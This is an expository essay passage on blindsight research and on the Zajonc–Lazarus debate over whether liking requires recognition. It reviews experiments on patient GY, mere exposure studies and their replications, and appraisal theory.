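GY described moving things in his blind area as a black shadow on a black background, and as "a mouse under a blanket". DB had a feeling that the O was smooth and the X jagged. EY could reach for a light but said it looked like nothing at all, and that he had more of an impression of where it was than of what it was.

Phillips finds these descriptions similar to healthy people's descriptions of barely visible stimuli. People who look at a word just before a mask hides it sometimes say that it seemed more like a mental image than a word on a screen. GY once explained his confidence about a flickering pattern by saying that he had imagined the flicker but had not actually seen it. He also said that his awareness of some faint stimuli should score "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that nobody can be more or less unaware, so GY must have had some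 dim awareness on the trials he would score minus one, but a single remark is weak evidence for this.

Experiments with colour give a better idea of what GY might experience. In 2010 Iona Alexander and Cowey found that he could tell a red patch from a blue one on 92% of trials. If he kept his eyes closed until the patch was on the screen, he scored 48%, which is chance. He said that a red patch gave him a stronger feeling than a green one when it suddenly appeared. So he seems to notice that something has happened, and how strongly it stands out, without seeing any colour.

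Contrary to Phillips, Brogaard and Gatzia conclude that GY perceives the colour itself unconsciously. They compare him to someone at a football match who works out which fans are Swedish from their blue and yellow face paint. She does not see that they are Swedish, and she would change her mind if she learned that the two sets of fans had swapped colours. In their view, GY likewise consciously feels an event and uses it as a clue to the colour.

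They may be right that GY has no experience of colour. But if he chooses "red" because he feels something stronger, a conscious feeling is guiding his choice. His case would then show only that someone can respond to a stimulus without experiencing a particular *feature* of it. This is a much more modest claim than the one that made the patients of the 1970s famous, which was that they responded without any experience.

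Phillips still has to explain why patients would deny experiences they do have. One reason is that they know ordinary sight from their good side, and a vague sense of something happening is nothing like it. They may also think of the tests as pointless guessing. In Phillips's view, GY had a further motive, because his importance to science depended largely on his not being conscious of what he could detect. He has also thought of himself as blind on one side since he was a boy, has flown to laboratories around the world, and reads the papers about himself.

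### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), the philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast and high-contrast ones. They think the case for unconscious vision rests on other stimuli, such as still or slow patterns of low contrast. They also doubt that a vague awareness of *something* is relevant, because an experience that is the same for two patterns cannot explain how a patient tells them apart.

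Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, including Lau. They weakened the stimuli in GY's good half until he discriminated them no better than those in his blind half. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good half and 3% in the blind half. If he was equally sensitive on both sides and only his criterion differed, it would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. Tiredness or a cautious personality could not explain this, because the same man did the same task on both sides. He was not generally unwilling to commit himself about the blind side either, since he bet money on his answers there just as often, although his bets matched his accuracy less well.

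Phillips had discussed this kind of result in his article, where he points out that two people can do equally well at a task for different reasons. A colour-blind driver may know that a traffic light is red because the top lamp is lit, while another driver goes by the colour. Similarly, GY may do equally well on both sides but have quite different experiences on each, and so apply different criteria to them. Michel and Lau answer that healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. GY's reports also change within the blind half when researchers alter the contrast, speed or position of a stimulus, even when his performance does not change to match. They think it is ad hoc to assume a new kind of hidden experience each time.

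Stoerig and Barth's experiments give some support to both sides. GY found that a moving bar in the blind half of his visual field matched a faint moving texture in his good half, and he could judge the direction and orientation of both about equally well. That is hard to explain if he experienced nothing in the blind half. But he could not find a match for anything that stayed still. He said any still pattern he could see in his good half was simply "visual" and therefore unlike whatever he was aware of in the blind half.

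The more fundamental disagreement is about what a criterion is. In Phillips's account, it determines what the patient *says*, but Michel and Lau propose a second criterion that determines what the patient *experiences*. They note that nerve cells that respond to elephants presumably fire now and then when there is no elephant, and we do not have a faint experience of an elephant each time. Activity in the visual system may therefore have to reach a certain level before it produces any experience. If damage to V1 raised that level, or weakened the activity so that it rarely reached it, a patient would deny seeing things because he had not experienced them. His scores could still be exactly those in the constructed example.

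Phillips anticipated this objection too. He replies that his account is simpler because it needs only one kind of criterion. He adds that patients report more when experimenters reword the question or offer a finer scale, and that such changes are more likely to affect what people say than what they see. The second argument is stronger. Michel and Lau describe independent evidence for a perceptual criterion, such as experiments in which changing V1 activity in mice made them more or less ready to respond but had little effect on their sensitivity. If that evidence holds up, simplicity is no longer a reason to prefer Phillips's account.

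Michel and Lau also explain the effect of wording, using an idea from Cowey. Patients may learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and could then truthfully say they were "aware" that something had appeared without having seen it. As for finer scales, Michel and Lau point to a patient called SL. Phillips cites her because she showed no sign of better-than-chance performance when she reported no experience. But she was at chance on four of her five tasks, yet reported some awareness on more than half the trials. Her reports of awareness therefore had little to do with the features she was supposed to judge.

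Michel and Lau also ask what would persuade a critic that blindsight is real. If every difference in criterion is only a difference in what people say, then two people with the same sensitivity can never differ in awareness. Kihlstrom had made much the same complaint about Eriksen. The complaint does not quite apply to Phillips, who leaves open whether perceptual criteria exist but argues that the evidence is against them in blindsight. Neither side has found a result that the other cannot accommodate, so it remains unsettled whether blindsight is behaviour without experience, though textbooks have often presented it as a clear example.

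### Two ways to measure GY's sensitivity

One finding counts against the idea that GY merely had a strict criterion. A person's d′ should be the same in a forced-choice task as in a yes-or-no task, once researchers divide the forced-choice value by √2 because two intervals provide more information than one. So Azzopardi and Cowey compared GY's d′ on the two tasks.

With moving bars and dots in GY's blind area, the two values agreed. They concluded that blindsight for these stimuli might be only a difference in criterion. With stationary stripes, however, GY was more sensitive in the forced choice at all four levels of contrast they tried, although healthy people showed no such difference. Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa later found a similar mismatch in monkeys with damage to V1. The brain seemed to have information about still patterns that could guide a forced choice but could not support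 a "yes" response.

Brogaard and Gatzia regard GY's results as support for unconscious perception because a forced choice is free of bias. Phillips agrees that it is, but places the bias in the "yes" and "no" answers. He therefore has to explain the gap in d′, not the absence of bias in the forced choice.

In 2001 Azzopardi and Cowey suggested an explanation themselves: GY's criterion may have been unstable. If someone's criterion shifts at random from trial to trial, it adds to the variation in their answers, and their d′ seems lower than it is. When the shifts have a standard deviation of σ, the measured value is

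measured d′ = true d′ / √(1 + σ²)

With a true d′ of 1.5 and a σ of 1, an experimenter would measure a d′ of about 1.06 in the yes-or-no task. The forced-choice result would be unaffected because that task needs no criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found some support for this in GY's answers to certain stimuli, which depended on his answer in the previous trial.

Phillips suggests that GY's criterion is unstable only for still objects because people keep a criterion steady by drawing on past experience, and GY makes no use of still objects in his blind area in daily life. He may make some use of moving ones, but Michel and Lau reply that nobody has shown that he does. They think GY can hold a steady criterion for movement but not for still patterns because he consciously experiences only the movement. An unstable criterion is therefore compatible with both views. To decide between them, researchers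 could test whether patients who rely on movement in the blind area have steadier criteria than patients who don't.

### Eye measures in eight patients

Since patients' reports are hard to interpret, Kronemer and colleagues looked for signs of awareness that do not depend on them. They studied eight people with damage to the visual pathways, recording pupil size, blinking and microsaccades, the tiny eye movements people make while staring at one point. All three change when healthy people consciously see something. The patients watched for red targets among other shapes and pressed a key when they saw or sensed one.

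Four patients reported some awareness in the blind area on more than 10% of trials, and as a group their eyes reacted to shapes there, though more weakly than on the good side. The other four rarely reported anything, and as a group their eyes did not react. The measure is not yet reliable enough to apply to single trials. A computer program using the eye data did no better than chance in either group at detecting whether a shape had appeared in the blind area, although for non-target shapes it did better with the first group than with the second.

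The most informative patient was P4, a 63-year-old man. He reported none of the targets in his blind area, but his eyes reacted to what appeared there, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt movement or vibration on that side, or saw something like static on an old television, and had assumed these sensations were random. When the researchers asked him to press a key whenever he had one, whether or not he thought it was related to the task, he responded to 54% of the targets and never when no target appeared.

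P4's case supports Phillips, because a standard test had missed experiences that P4 had. But the test missed them because P4 had not realised that the sensations had anything to do with the screen, not because he was being cautious. The case also illustrates Michel and Lau's point about vague awareness. On the 54 trials where he felt something, P4 chose the correct one of two orientations 34 times (63%), slightly better than chance. He described these choices as instinct, and his reports of vibration or movement would not explain how he knew which way the target was turned.

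Another patient, P5, shows the limits of the method. When something appeared in her blind area, her blinks and microsaccades changed much as they did for things on her good side, but she hardly ever reported anything there. Her eyes may have been reacting to things she did not experience, but Kronemer and colleagues say they cannot rule out that she had experiences she did not report. Researchers know that these eye reactions go with awareness only because they have compared them with what people report, so they cannot easily justify trusting the reactions over a report when the two disagree.

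### A mouse model

Bhatla and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of the brain conscious vision depends on. They used mice because the necessary interventions could not be carried out on people. They trained the mice to run towards striped targets in a virtual-reality display. A central target was always present, and the mouse got a reward for running to it unless a second target appeared on the left or right, in which case it had to run to that side. A mouse that saw nothing at the sides would therefore do best to run to the centre. Before surgery, the mice were correct on more than 95% of trials.

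The researchers then removed V1 on the left. When targets appeared on the right and in the centre, most of the mice now ran to the centre. But when only the target on the right appeared, they ran to the right more often than when the display was blank. Of 16 mice, 14 acted as if they were blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 did significantly better without a central target. In a separate task with no central target, mice without left V1 could still distinguish a near target on the right from a far one.

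The phrase "putatively conscious vision" in the paper's title refers to what the mice lost. Calling this vision conscious depends on treating the run to the centre as a report that the mouse does not see the other target. Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no access to what a mouse experiences, and they consider other explanations for its behaviour. The most serious is that the target on the right had become less noticeable, so the mouse ignored it when there was a stronger one in the centre.

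To test this, they dimmed the right-hand target for mice that had not had surgery until these mice also ran to the centre. When the dim target then appeared alone, the mice ran to the right no more often than with no target. After the researchers restored its brightness and removed left V1, the same mice could find it when it was alone. So dimming the target did not reproduce the effect of surgery, at least at the levels they tried, though they accept that other ways of making it less noticeable might.

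The experiment does not rule out Phillips's explanation for people. When a central target is present, the mouse has to decide whether the evidence of another target is strong enough to leave the centre, which is a yes-or-no decision that depends on a criterion. Without the central target, it can go wherever the evidence is strongest, as in a forced choice. Healthy mice ran to the centre only when the other target was so dim that they could hardly detect it, whereas mice without V1 ran there even though they could still detect the other target. They may have lost the experience of that target, or they may have had a strange, weak experience of it and become stricter about what counted as a target.

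When Bhatla and colleagues temporarily silenced the left hippocampus, which is better known for its role in memory and navigation, the mice behaved much as they had after losing V1. The researchers infer that the hippocampus supports conscious vision. They note that people with lasting hippocampal damage do not report losing their sight, and suggest that other parts of the brain take over in time. In the mice, destroying the hippocampus alone had no lasting effect on vision either, but destroying it together with V1 did. These results show that the hippocampus can matter for choosing a target on one side over another in the centre. They are evidence about consciousness only if that choice depends on what the mouse experiences, and the main reason to think it does is that the mice's behaviour resembles that of human patients whose own experience is in dispute.

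## Zajonc's evidence that liking does not need recognition, 1968 to 1980

GY's guesses about emotional faces did not show whether people can have feelings about things they do not recognise. Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, had already looked for such feelings in people with normal sight and hearing. He argued in *Feeling and Thinking* (1980) that people can come to like something without recognising it, and that liking may be their first reaction to it.

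### Two systems

Most psychologists at the time assumed that people have to know what something is before they can like it. On this view, a woman who meets John first notices that he is intelligent, rich and compassionate, then weighs and combines these qualities to arrive at how much she likes him. Edward Titchener had explained the appeal of familiar things in a similar way in 1910. He thought that recognising them gives us a "glow of warmth".

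Zajonc proposed that feeling and cognition come from two partly independent systems. A vague feeling arises as soon as the senses register something, and it can influence the slower process of identifying it. He was writing about liking and disliking, and he excluded emotions such as anger, guilt and surprise. He accepted that thoughts can produce feelings, as when someone gets the punch line of a joke, but denied that thoughts always have to come first.

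His best-known example is a rabbit that meets a snake. The rabbit has no time to judge how likely the snake is to strike. To escape, it has to run before it has identified the movement beside it as a snake. Like James's dark form in the woods, the example is about reacting before identification, not before awareness. It also involves some cognition in the broad sense, since the rabbit's brain has to distinguish this movement from grass in the wind. Zajonc allowed for that by requiring only that the cognition be minimal. A sceptic could add that the rabbit could escape equally well by reflex, without feeling anything.

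If people can like a thing before they recognise it, they must be responding to something about it. Zajonc called the features that help us recognise things and tell them apart "discriminanda", and he proposed a separate class, "preferenda", that produce liking. He thought preferenda were coarse and vague, and that they depended partly on the person's internal state, because liking can change while the object stays the same. He admitted that he could not describe them very specifically. One of his reasons for believing in them came from research on colour. Brightness, hue and saturation explain nearly all of people's judgements about which colours are similar, but he doubted that anyone could discover those three dimensions by studying which colours people prefer.

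Zajonc also speculated about how liking could be faster than recognition. Whether something is safe or dangerous has only two possible answers, and many cues bear on it. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon had shown in 1956 that engineers can build reliable circuits from unreliable relays if enough of them work in parallel. Similarly, if a rabbit has five independent danger detectors, each of which misses half of all predators, and it runs when any one of them fires, it will run from 97% of predators. If each detector also fires at 5% of harmless things, the rabbit will run from about 23% of those, which probably does it little harm. Recognition is harder to speed up this way because a single feature, such as a face being male, seldom tells us whether we have seen something before.

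This explains how feeling could come first, but there was little evidence that it does. Wilhelm Wundt had claimed in the 1890s that feelings enter consciousness before ideas do. In 1909, T. Nakashima timed people's judgements and found that they were no quicker to say which of two stimuli they preferred than to compare the stimuli's pitch or hue. Zajonc objected that the two tasks were not equally hard, since someone can easily see that two shades differ without preferring either. He was right about the flaw, but the study still did not support Wundt.

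### Words, ideographs and melodies

Zajonc's main evidence came from the *mere exposure effect*, the finding that people like things more after encountering them repeatedly. He had argued for it in 1968. In both leading explanations of the 1970s, the liking resulted from cognition, for example from learning to recognise the object.

In 1971 Margaret Matlin showed people Turkish-like words, some of them three times and others six. She then mixed in words they had not seen, and asked them how much they liked each word and whether it was old or new. William Wilson later ran a similar test with random sequences of tones. He played each melody five times in one ear while the listener heard a story in the other and checked it against a printed text. Afterwards he played the melodies again, along with new ones, without the distraction. These are the average liking ratings that Zajonc reported from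 both researchers:

| | Heard or seen before, called "old" | Not heard or seen before, called "old" | Heard or seen before, called "new" | Not heard or seen before, called "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin's words | 4.90 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| Wilson's melodies, first experiment | 4.20 | 3.75 | 4.03 | 3.07 |
| Wilson's melodies, second experiment | 3.51 | 3.03 | 3.85 | 3.02 |

The two right-hand columns matter most for Zajonc. Among the words they believed were new, Matlin's participants gave higher ratings to those they had seen. But the difference was only 0.30, compared with 0.70 among the words they called old. They also liked unseen words better if they mistakenly thought they had seen them. Her results suggest that exposure can increase liking without recognition, and that a sense of recognition adds to it, much as Titchener would have expected.

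Richard Moreland and Zajonc showed people Japanese ideographs 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27 times each. People failed to recognise many of them, including some they had seen 27 times. Even among the ideographs they judged unfamiliar, people tended to find those shown more often more attractive, with a correlation of 0.43 in one experiment and 0.50 in another.

Signal detection theory suggests how familiarity could have produced these correlations. Suppose the ideographs a man has seen often feel, on average, one standard deviation more familiar than those he has never seen. He calls an ideograph familiar only if the feeling is more than one standard deviation above the average for unseen ones. Among the ideographs he calls *unfamiliar*, those he has seen are then on average 0.20 standard deviations above that unseen average, and those he hasn't seen are 0.29 below it, so about half of the original difference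 remains. If familiarity makes him like things, he will prefer the ideographs he has seen even among those he fails to recognise.

Moreland and Zajonc also compared two causal models of their data. In the first, exposure improved recognition and separately increased liking. In the second, exposure could increase liking only by improving recognition. Chi-square, which is lower when a model fits the data better, was 39.0 for the first model and 83.6 for the second. The first model had one more adjustable quantity, which always improves the fit a little, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of 44.6.

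The comparison counts against the idea that all of the liking comes from recognition. It is weaker support for Zajonc's own model, which scored 39.0. A correct model would be expected to score about 5 on this test and would exceed 15 only about once in a hundred times. In a large sample even a small error in a model can raise the score, so 39.0 doesn't prove the model badly wrong. Still, Zajonc's model was only the better of the two, and neither fitted well. Zajonc acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

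Wilson's melodies were stronger evidence because the distraction had nearly abolished recognition. His listeners were right about which melodies were old 59% of the time in one experiment and 53% in the other. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.46 and 0.15, so little familiarity remained that could have fallen below the listeners' criterion for calling a melody old. Yet they clearly preferred the melodies they had heard. In both experiments this preference was larger among melodies they called new than among melodies they called old, the reverse of Matlin's result.

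### Octagons for a millisecond

Wilson, who by then had changed his name to Kunst-Wilson, next tried the same thing with vision. For *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) generated 20 irregular octagons at random and divided them into two sets of ten. Each of the 24 participants saw one set. Every octagon appeared five times, for one millisecond each time, in solid black on white. At full brightness people could still recognise the shapes afterwards, so the experimenters dimmed the light with filters until people in preliminary studies no longer could.

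The participants then looked at ten pairs of octagons, each pair for a full second. One octagon in each pair was old and the other was new. The participants said which one they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. Half of them answered the first question for all the pairs before starting on the second, and the other half did the reverse.

When asked which octagon they had seen before, participants picked the old one 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When asked which they preferred, they picked it 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 participants preferred the old octagons overall, and only five did better than chance at recognising them. Someone who answers at random has about a 38% chance of choosing the old octagon in more than half of ten pairs, because exactly five is a common score, so luck alone would have produced about nine such people on each question.

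With 240 answers to each question, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The true rate of recognition could have been as high as 54% and the true rate of preference as low as 54%, so the two rates probably differ, but one small experiment is not enough to be certain. The paired design removes the problem with the ideographs. Participants had to choose one octagon from each pair, so a strict criterion for saying "old" could not hide a feeling of familiarity.

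Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc also asked people how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 3. Confidence averaged 2.29 for liking and 1.60 for recognition. People might have been surer about liking only because nobody can be wrong about what they like, so in another experiment the researchers told people that art critics had rated the shapes, and asked which shape merely seemed more familiar. People were still more confident about the shapes' aesthetic value than about their familiarity. In the original experiment, however, the preference for old octagons came from choices people felt at least half sure about. When they said they were only guessing, they preferred the old octagon just 48% of the time.

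Participants took an average of 2.76 seconds to state a preference and 2.97 seconds to make a recognition judgement. Zajonc called this difference borderline significant in *Feeling and Thinking*, but the paper on the octagons reports it as not significant. Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence that liking comes before recognition, because someone who takes nearly three seconds to answer either question has had time for a great deal of cognition. The octagon results bear on whether liking can occur without recognition, and hardly at all on whether it comes first.

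### Forgetting a shape and not seeing it

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's experiment did not test their conclusion that people can develop preferences even when they have too little information to tell whether anything was shown. They never asked participants to distinguish a flash that contained an octagon from one that didn't, or to say which octagon had just appeared. Participants had to acknowledge each flash aloud, so they were aware of something.

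People can see a one-millisecond flash, and a camera flash can be about that brief. Visibility depends mainly on how much light reaches the eye and whether a mask follows, and Zajonc mentioned that he and Kunst-Wilson had used no mask. They had also adjusted the brightness until people's memory failed, which might happen well before their vision does. A participant could have glimpsed a jagged black shape fifty times and still been unable, a few minutes later, to pick out the ten shapes she had seen from a set of twenty similar ones. The experimenters had told her beforehand that the slides would be too brief for her to really see, which was unlikely to encourage her to mention a glimpse.

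*Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) points out that a recognition test given after the exposures measures long-term memory directly, but awareness at the time only indirectly. The same applies to Wilson's listeners, who were attending to a story. Nobody asked them while the tones were playing whether they could hear them.

None of this refutes affective primacy, because Zajonc's hypothesis is about recognition. If people like a shape better because they have seen it, even though they have forgotten seeing it, then liking does not need conscious recognition, and he was right about that much. The objection applies to those who cite the octagons as evidence of unconscious perception. Zajonc later became one of them, and his review *Mere Exposure* (2001) counts the effect among those that occur even when people are unaware of the stimuli.

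The octagon experiment may not show liking without *any* cognition. Zajonc granted that participants must have discriminated between the octagons at a level they had no conscious access to. Five flashes of a random octagon could not make a person prefer it to another unless the brain had kept some trace of its shape. We could call this unconscious recognition, and Lazarus would soon argue that Zajonc had defined cognition too narrowly.

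The trace is also hard to reconcile with the idea of preferenda. Half the participants had seen one set and half the other, so people did not prefer the old shapes simply because they were prettier. They had to be responding to something specific enough to distinguish one irregular octagon from another, and a gross, vague feature would not do that. Zajonc could answer that the memory held this information but only the system for liking could use it. The systems for liking and recognition would then differ in their access to a memory, and he would not need a special class of features.

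Zajonc conceded near the end of *Feeling and Thinking* that his language was stronger than his logic or evidence justified. He wrote that one of his aims was to persuade psychologists that feeling need not always come last.

### Ease of processing

Other psychologists explained the octagon result without a separate system for feeling. We process a shape a little more easily when we have seen it before, even if we don't remember it. Psychologists call this ease *perceptual fluency*. In the octagon experiment, the five flashes would have made the old shape in each pair slightly easier to process. A participant asked which one she likes notices that one shape seems easier to process, doesn't know why, and mistakes this ease for liking.

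Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino developed this account in the 1990s, adding that people discount the ease if they know where it comes from. If a woman realises that a shape is easy to take in because she has just seen it ten times, she will not conclude that it is attractive. If so, exposure should increase liking more when people don't know about it. In a 1994 experiment, which de Zilva and colleagues summarise, the effect was weaker when Bornstein and D'Agostino told participants that they had seen all the test stimuli before, and stronger when participants were told that all the stimuli were new.

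The prediction also seemed to fit the wider literature. In a 1989 meta-analysis of 20 years of research, Bornstein had found larger effects for stimuli that people had not consciously perceived. He and D'Agostino tested this directly in 1992 by showing people polygons, abstract drawings and photographs up to 20 times, some for 5 milliseconds and others for 500. With more showings, people got better at recognising the 500-millisecond stimuli but not the 5-millisecond ones. They came to like both kinds more, but the effect was larger for the 5-millisecond ones.

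De Zilva and colleagues point out that the two kinds of stimuli differed in duration as well as awareness. Bornstein's meta-analysis had found stronger effects with exposures of less than a second than with longer ones. People may get bored of a polygon shown 20 times for half a second each. The 1992 result is therefore weak evidence that unawareness itself strengthens the effect.

It is also unclear why the participants couldn't use the same ease to recognise the old octagon, since a shape that is easy to take in could seem familiar as readily as likeable. Perhaps they approached the two questions differently. When asked what they had seen, they may have searched for a memory of the shape, found none, and guessed, whereas the question about liking may have led them to go by their overall impression. The follow-up in which people said which octagon merely *seemed* more familiar would have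 been a good test of this, but Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc reported only those people's confidence, not their accuracy.

More recently, Addante and Leynes, in *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, directly altered how easy pictures were to see by changing their clarity, while recording people's brain activity. In one experiment they kept the clarity constant within each block of trials, and in another they varied it at random, so that a picture could seem easy or hard compared with the one before. They concluded that perceived ease, or fluency, does produce mere exposure effects. In *Mere Exposure*, Zajonc argued that neither recognition memory nor fluency can account for the effect, and that it may be a form of conditioning in which we learn that something is safe each time we meet it and nothing bad happens.

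Both sides can accept that people do not need to recognise a shape to prefer it. But if ease of processing explains the octagon results, the preference comes after the visual system has processed the shape, so it would not be a first reaction from an independent system. Whether the preference involves a feeling depends on the version of the theory. If ease is mildly pleasant in itself, as some versions hold, participants did have an affective reaction. If they only mistook ease for liking, they may have felt nothing about the octagons until someone asked which they preferred.

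### Attempts to repeat the effect

Psychologists have found mere exposure effects in well over a hundred experiments, mostly with stimuli that people could plainly see. A 2017 meta-analysis of 81 articles found that liking for pictures and other visual stimuli tends to rise with repetition and then fall. The timing of the ratings may matter too. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* reports that ratings often decline when people judge an image each time they see it, whereas in a typical mere exposure experiment they give their ratings after the repeated viewings.

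Some recent attempts to find the effect have failed even with visible stimuli. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (2022), wanted to help elderly people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of the staff and residents in advance. They first tested whether repetition made people like faces more, in four online experiments with 92 to 96 people each. They showed faces for between a tenth of a second and a second, up to seven times. Repetition did not increase liking in any of the experiments, among older or younger adults. In every experiment the data were at least 16 times more likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one.

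Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they would like one stranger more than another, which could hide a small effect. They also suggest that the effect may shrink as researchers test more varied groups of people. *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024) found that people who had just meditated preferred faces they had seen before, but a control group showed no such preference. The preregistered experiments in *Headlines win elections* (2023), however, found that people were more inclined to vote for fictitious candidates whose names they had come across in the news, even when the coverage was neutral. The effect probably exists but is less dependable than its reputation suggests.

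The evidence is weaker for stimuli that people don't recognise. In three experiments published as *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* (1993), Fox and Burns found no increase in liking for such stimuli, meaningful or not. In 2007, Ben Newell and David Shanks compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds. People preferred the stimuli they had seen before only when they had seen them for 400 milliseconds and the greatest number of times, which was also when they recognised them best.

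A larger study's results were closer to Zajonc's view. Stafford (2012) slipped brand logos into his first-year psychology lectures and tested more than 200 students weeks later. They preferred the logos from the lectures whether or not they recognised them. But they were more likely to prefer a logo they recognised, and in the paper he wrote with Grimes, this was true even when the recognition was mistaken. Matlin had found the same pattern in 1971. It contradicts Bornstein's view that recognition weakens the effect and supports Zajonc's claim that liking can occur without recognition, though the students had presumably seen the logos clearly in the lectures.

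To find out whether exposure works on people who never see the stimulus, researchers have to ask them at the time whether they saw it. De Zilva and colleagues did this using continuous flash suppression. Participants wore glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye received a different image. One eye received a meaningless outline for one second while rapidly changing patterns flashed in the other, which usually kept the outline out of awareness the whole time. In a comparison condition, both eyes received the outline for the same length of time, and people could see it. After every exposure, participants reported whether they had seen an outline.

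De Zilva and colleagues began their first experiment with 1,005 students. Among the 597 with complete data for outlines they had never reported seeing, pleasantness ratings did not rise between 0 and 20 exposures. Ratings rose slightly for the visible outlines, but the difference between conditions was too small to be reliable. The second experiment, with 240 students, used faces, which are easier to tell apart. Exposure had a substantial effect on ratings of visible faces and none on ratings of hidden ones, and the difference was statistically significant in the 65 people with complete data for both.

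In the first experiment, 36% of the students saw something that the technique was supposed to hide, and in the second, 64% did. These students tended to give slightly higher ratings to stimuli that had become visible more often. Most earlier studies checked awareness only with a recognition test at the end, which would not have excluded any of these students. De Zilva and colleagues think that such people may have produced some of the effects that others attributed to unconscious exposure.

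The students answered only "yes" or "no" about whether they had seen an outline, so some may not have reported faint glimpses. Such glimpses could have explained an increase in liking, but they can't easily explain why there wasn't one. A better defence of unconscious mere exposure is that the flashing patterns may block more of the brain's processing than a brief flash does, so a face might not leave the kind of trace that Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's octagons left. De Zilva and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot exclude this.

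## Lazarus's reply and what the two psychologists disagreed about

Richard Lazarus studied stress at the University of California, Berkeley, and based most of his work on the idea that emotions depend on how people evaluate their situation. *Feeling and Thinking* did not mention him, and Kappas finds it oddly vague about whom Zajonc was criticising. Lazarus still took the paper as a challenge to his theory, and the two argued about it in the journal *American Psychologist* until 1984.

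### The exchange

Lazarus's first reply, in 1981, was only two pages long. A year later, in "Thoughts on the Relations Between Emotion and Cognition", he argued at more length that every emotion depends on cognition. He thought people can grasp at once, from very little information, that something might harm them, and that it was a mistake to picture cognition as a slow process that builds meaning step by step from meaningless pieces of information. Suppose a driver brakes hard because something has moved at the edge of the road. In Lazarus's view, she has appraised it as a threat before working out whether it is a child or a plastic bag.

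Zajonc answered in "On the Primacy of Affect" (1984). He made the fairly modest claim that affect and cognition usually work together but are partly independent, so affect can *sometimes* arise without any cognition before it. He complained that Lazarus had made his own theory true by definition, by stretching the word "cognition" to cover even the simplest sensory processes. He also listed findings that he thought appraisal could not explain. Drugs and hormones can change people's moods. A nerve pathway runs from the eye straight to the hypothalamus, a small brain region that helps control the body's emotional reactions. Animals learn to avoid a food they ate before becoming sick, even if they were under anaesthetic during the sickness.

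Lazarus (1984) replied in the same issue with *On the primacy of cognition*. He questioned whether liking a sensation is an emotion at all, and emphasised that the question of which comes first, emotion or cognition, was indeterminate.

### Knowledge and appraisal

Seven years later, in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) took what he called the strongest position possible. He argued that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient for emotion, while knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

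Lazarus used "knowledge" to mean what a person believes about how things work, in general and in the situation at hand, and "appraisal" to mean their evaluation of what this means for their own well-being. For example, two neighbours may both know that a local factory is about to close, but only the one who works there becomes anxious. Lazarus's own example was about failure. He wrote that people in Japan tend to feel worse about failing through lack of effort, whereas Americans feel worse about lacking ability and may even use lack of effort as an excuse. So to predict how someone will feel, we need to know what matters to them as well as how they explain what happened.

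Lazarus thought that people could appraise something without reasoning about it. He suspected that automatic appraisals dominate much of our emotional lives, and that many of them are unconscious. He was uneasy during take-off and landing even though he knew that flying was safe. To explain this, he supposed that a person can make two contradictory appraisals at once, one automatic and one deliberate. Arnold had said something similar about the finger jabbed at the eye.

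An experiment from his laboratory illustrates the difference between the two kinds. In 1970 C. H. Folkins told people that they would receive an electric shock after a wait of between 30 seconds and several minutes. Those with the shortest wait showed the most stress. People who had three or five minutes reassured themselves that a university researcher wouldn't dare to injure them and that a battery-operated device could not do much harm. Lazarus concluded that a short wait leaves time only for an elemental dread, which people can reappraise if they have longer.

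This is decent evidence that thoughts can change an emotion, though stress may also fade for other reasons during a longer wait, and the reassuring thoughts may come afterwards. It doesn't test whether an emotion can occur without an appraisal, since everyone in the experiment had just read a sign announcing a shock. Lazarus needed to show both that thoughts can change an emotion and that every emotion requires an appraisal, but most of his evidence was for the first claim.

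Lazarus also relied on research with infants, because Zajonc's supporters could argue that babies feel before they can think. Babies become afraid of a drop only after they have begun to crawl, which suggests that they have to learn that heights are dangerous. In a study by Craig Stenberg and Joseph Campos, an experimenter held babies' arms still. Three-month-olds showed only general distress, four-month-olds looked angry and stared at the restraining hand, and seven-month-olds looked at the experimenter's face. Anger seems to appear as babies start to understand who or what is obstructing them, much as Lazarus would expect. But the three-month-olds were already upset, and there is less evidence that their distress involved an appraisal than there is for the older babies' reactions.

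### Whether any evidence could refute Lazarus

Zajonc's most serious charge was that no observation could count against Lazarus's theory. If someone has an emotion and shows no sign of having evaluated anything, Lazarus can say that the appraisal was instantaneous and unconscious. The emotion is then the only evidence for the appraisal that is supposed to have caused it.

Lazarus's discussion of cocaine shows why Zajonc was worried. One theory is that the drug causes euphoria by flooding the gaps between nerve cells with chemicals such as dopamine. Lazarus suggested that cocaine might instead make people feel energetic, confident and powerful, and that they become euphoric because they appraise their situation accordingly. He said the drug would count against his view only if someone showed that it changes mood without any cognition in between. But he also held that people and animals are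 evaluating their circumstances all the time, except under surgical anaesthesia. If so, whenever a drug changes someone's mood, they will also be making some appraisal that could explain the change.

The exception for anaesthesia doesn't make the theory much easier to test. Zajonc's animals could not have appraised their sickness while they were unconscious, but Lazarus could say that they appraised the food as harmful when they next tasted it.

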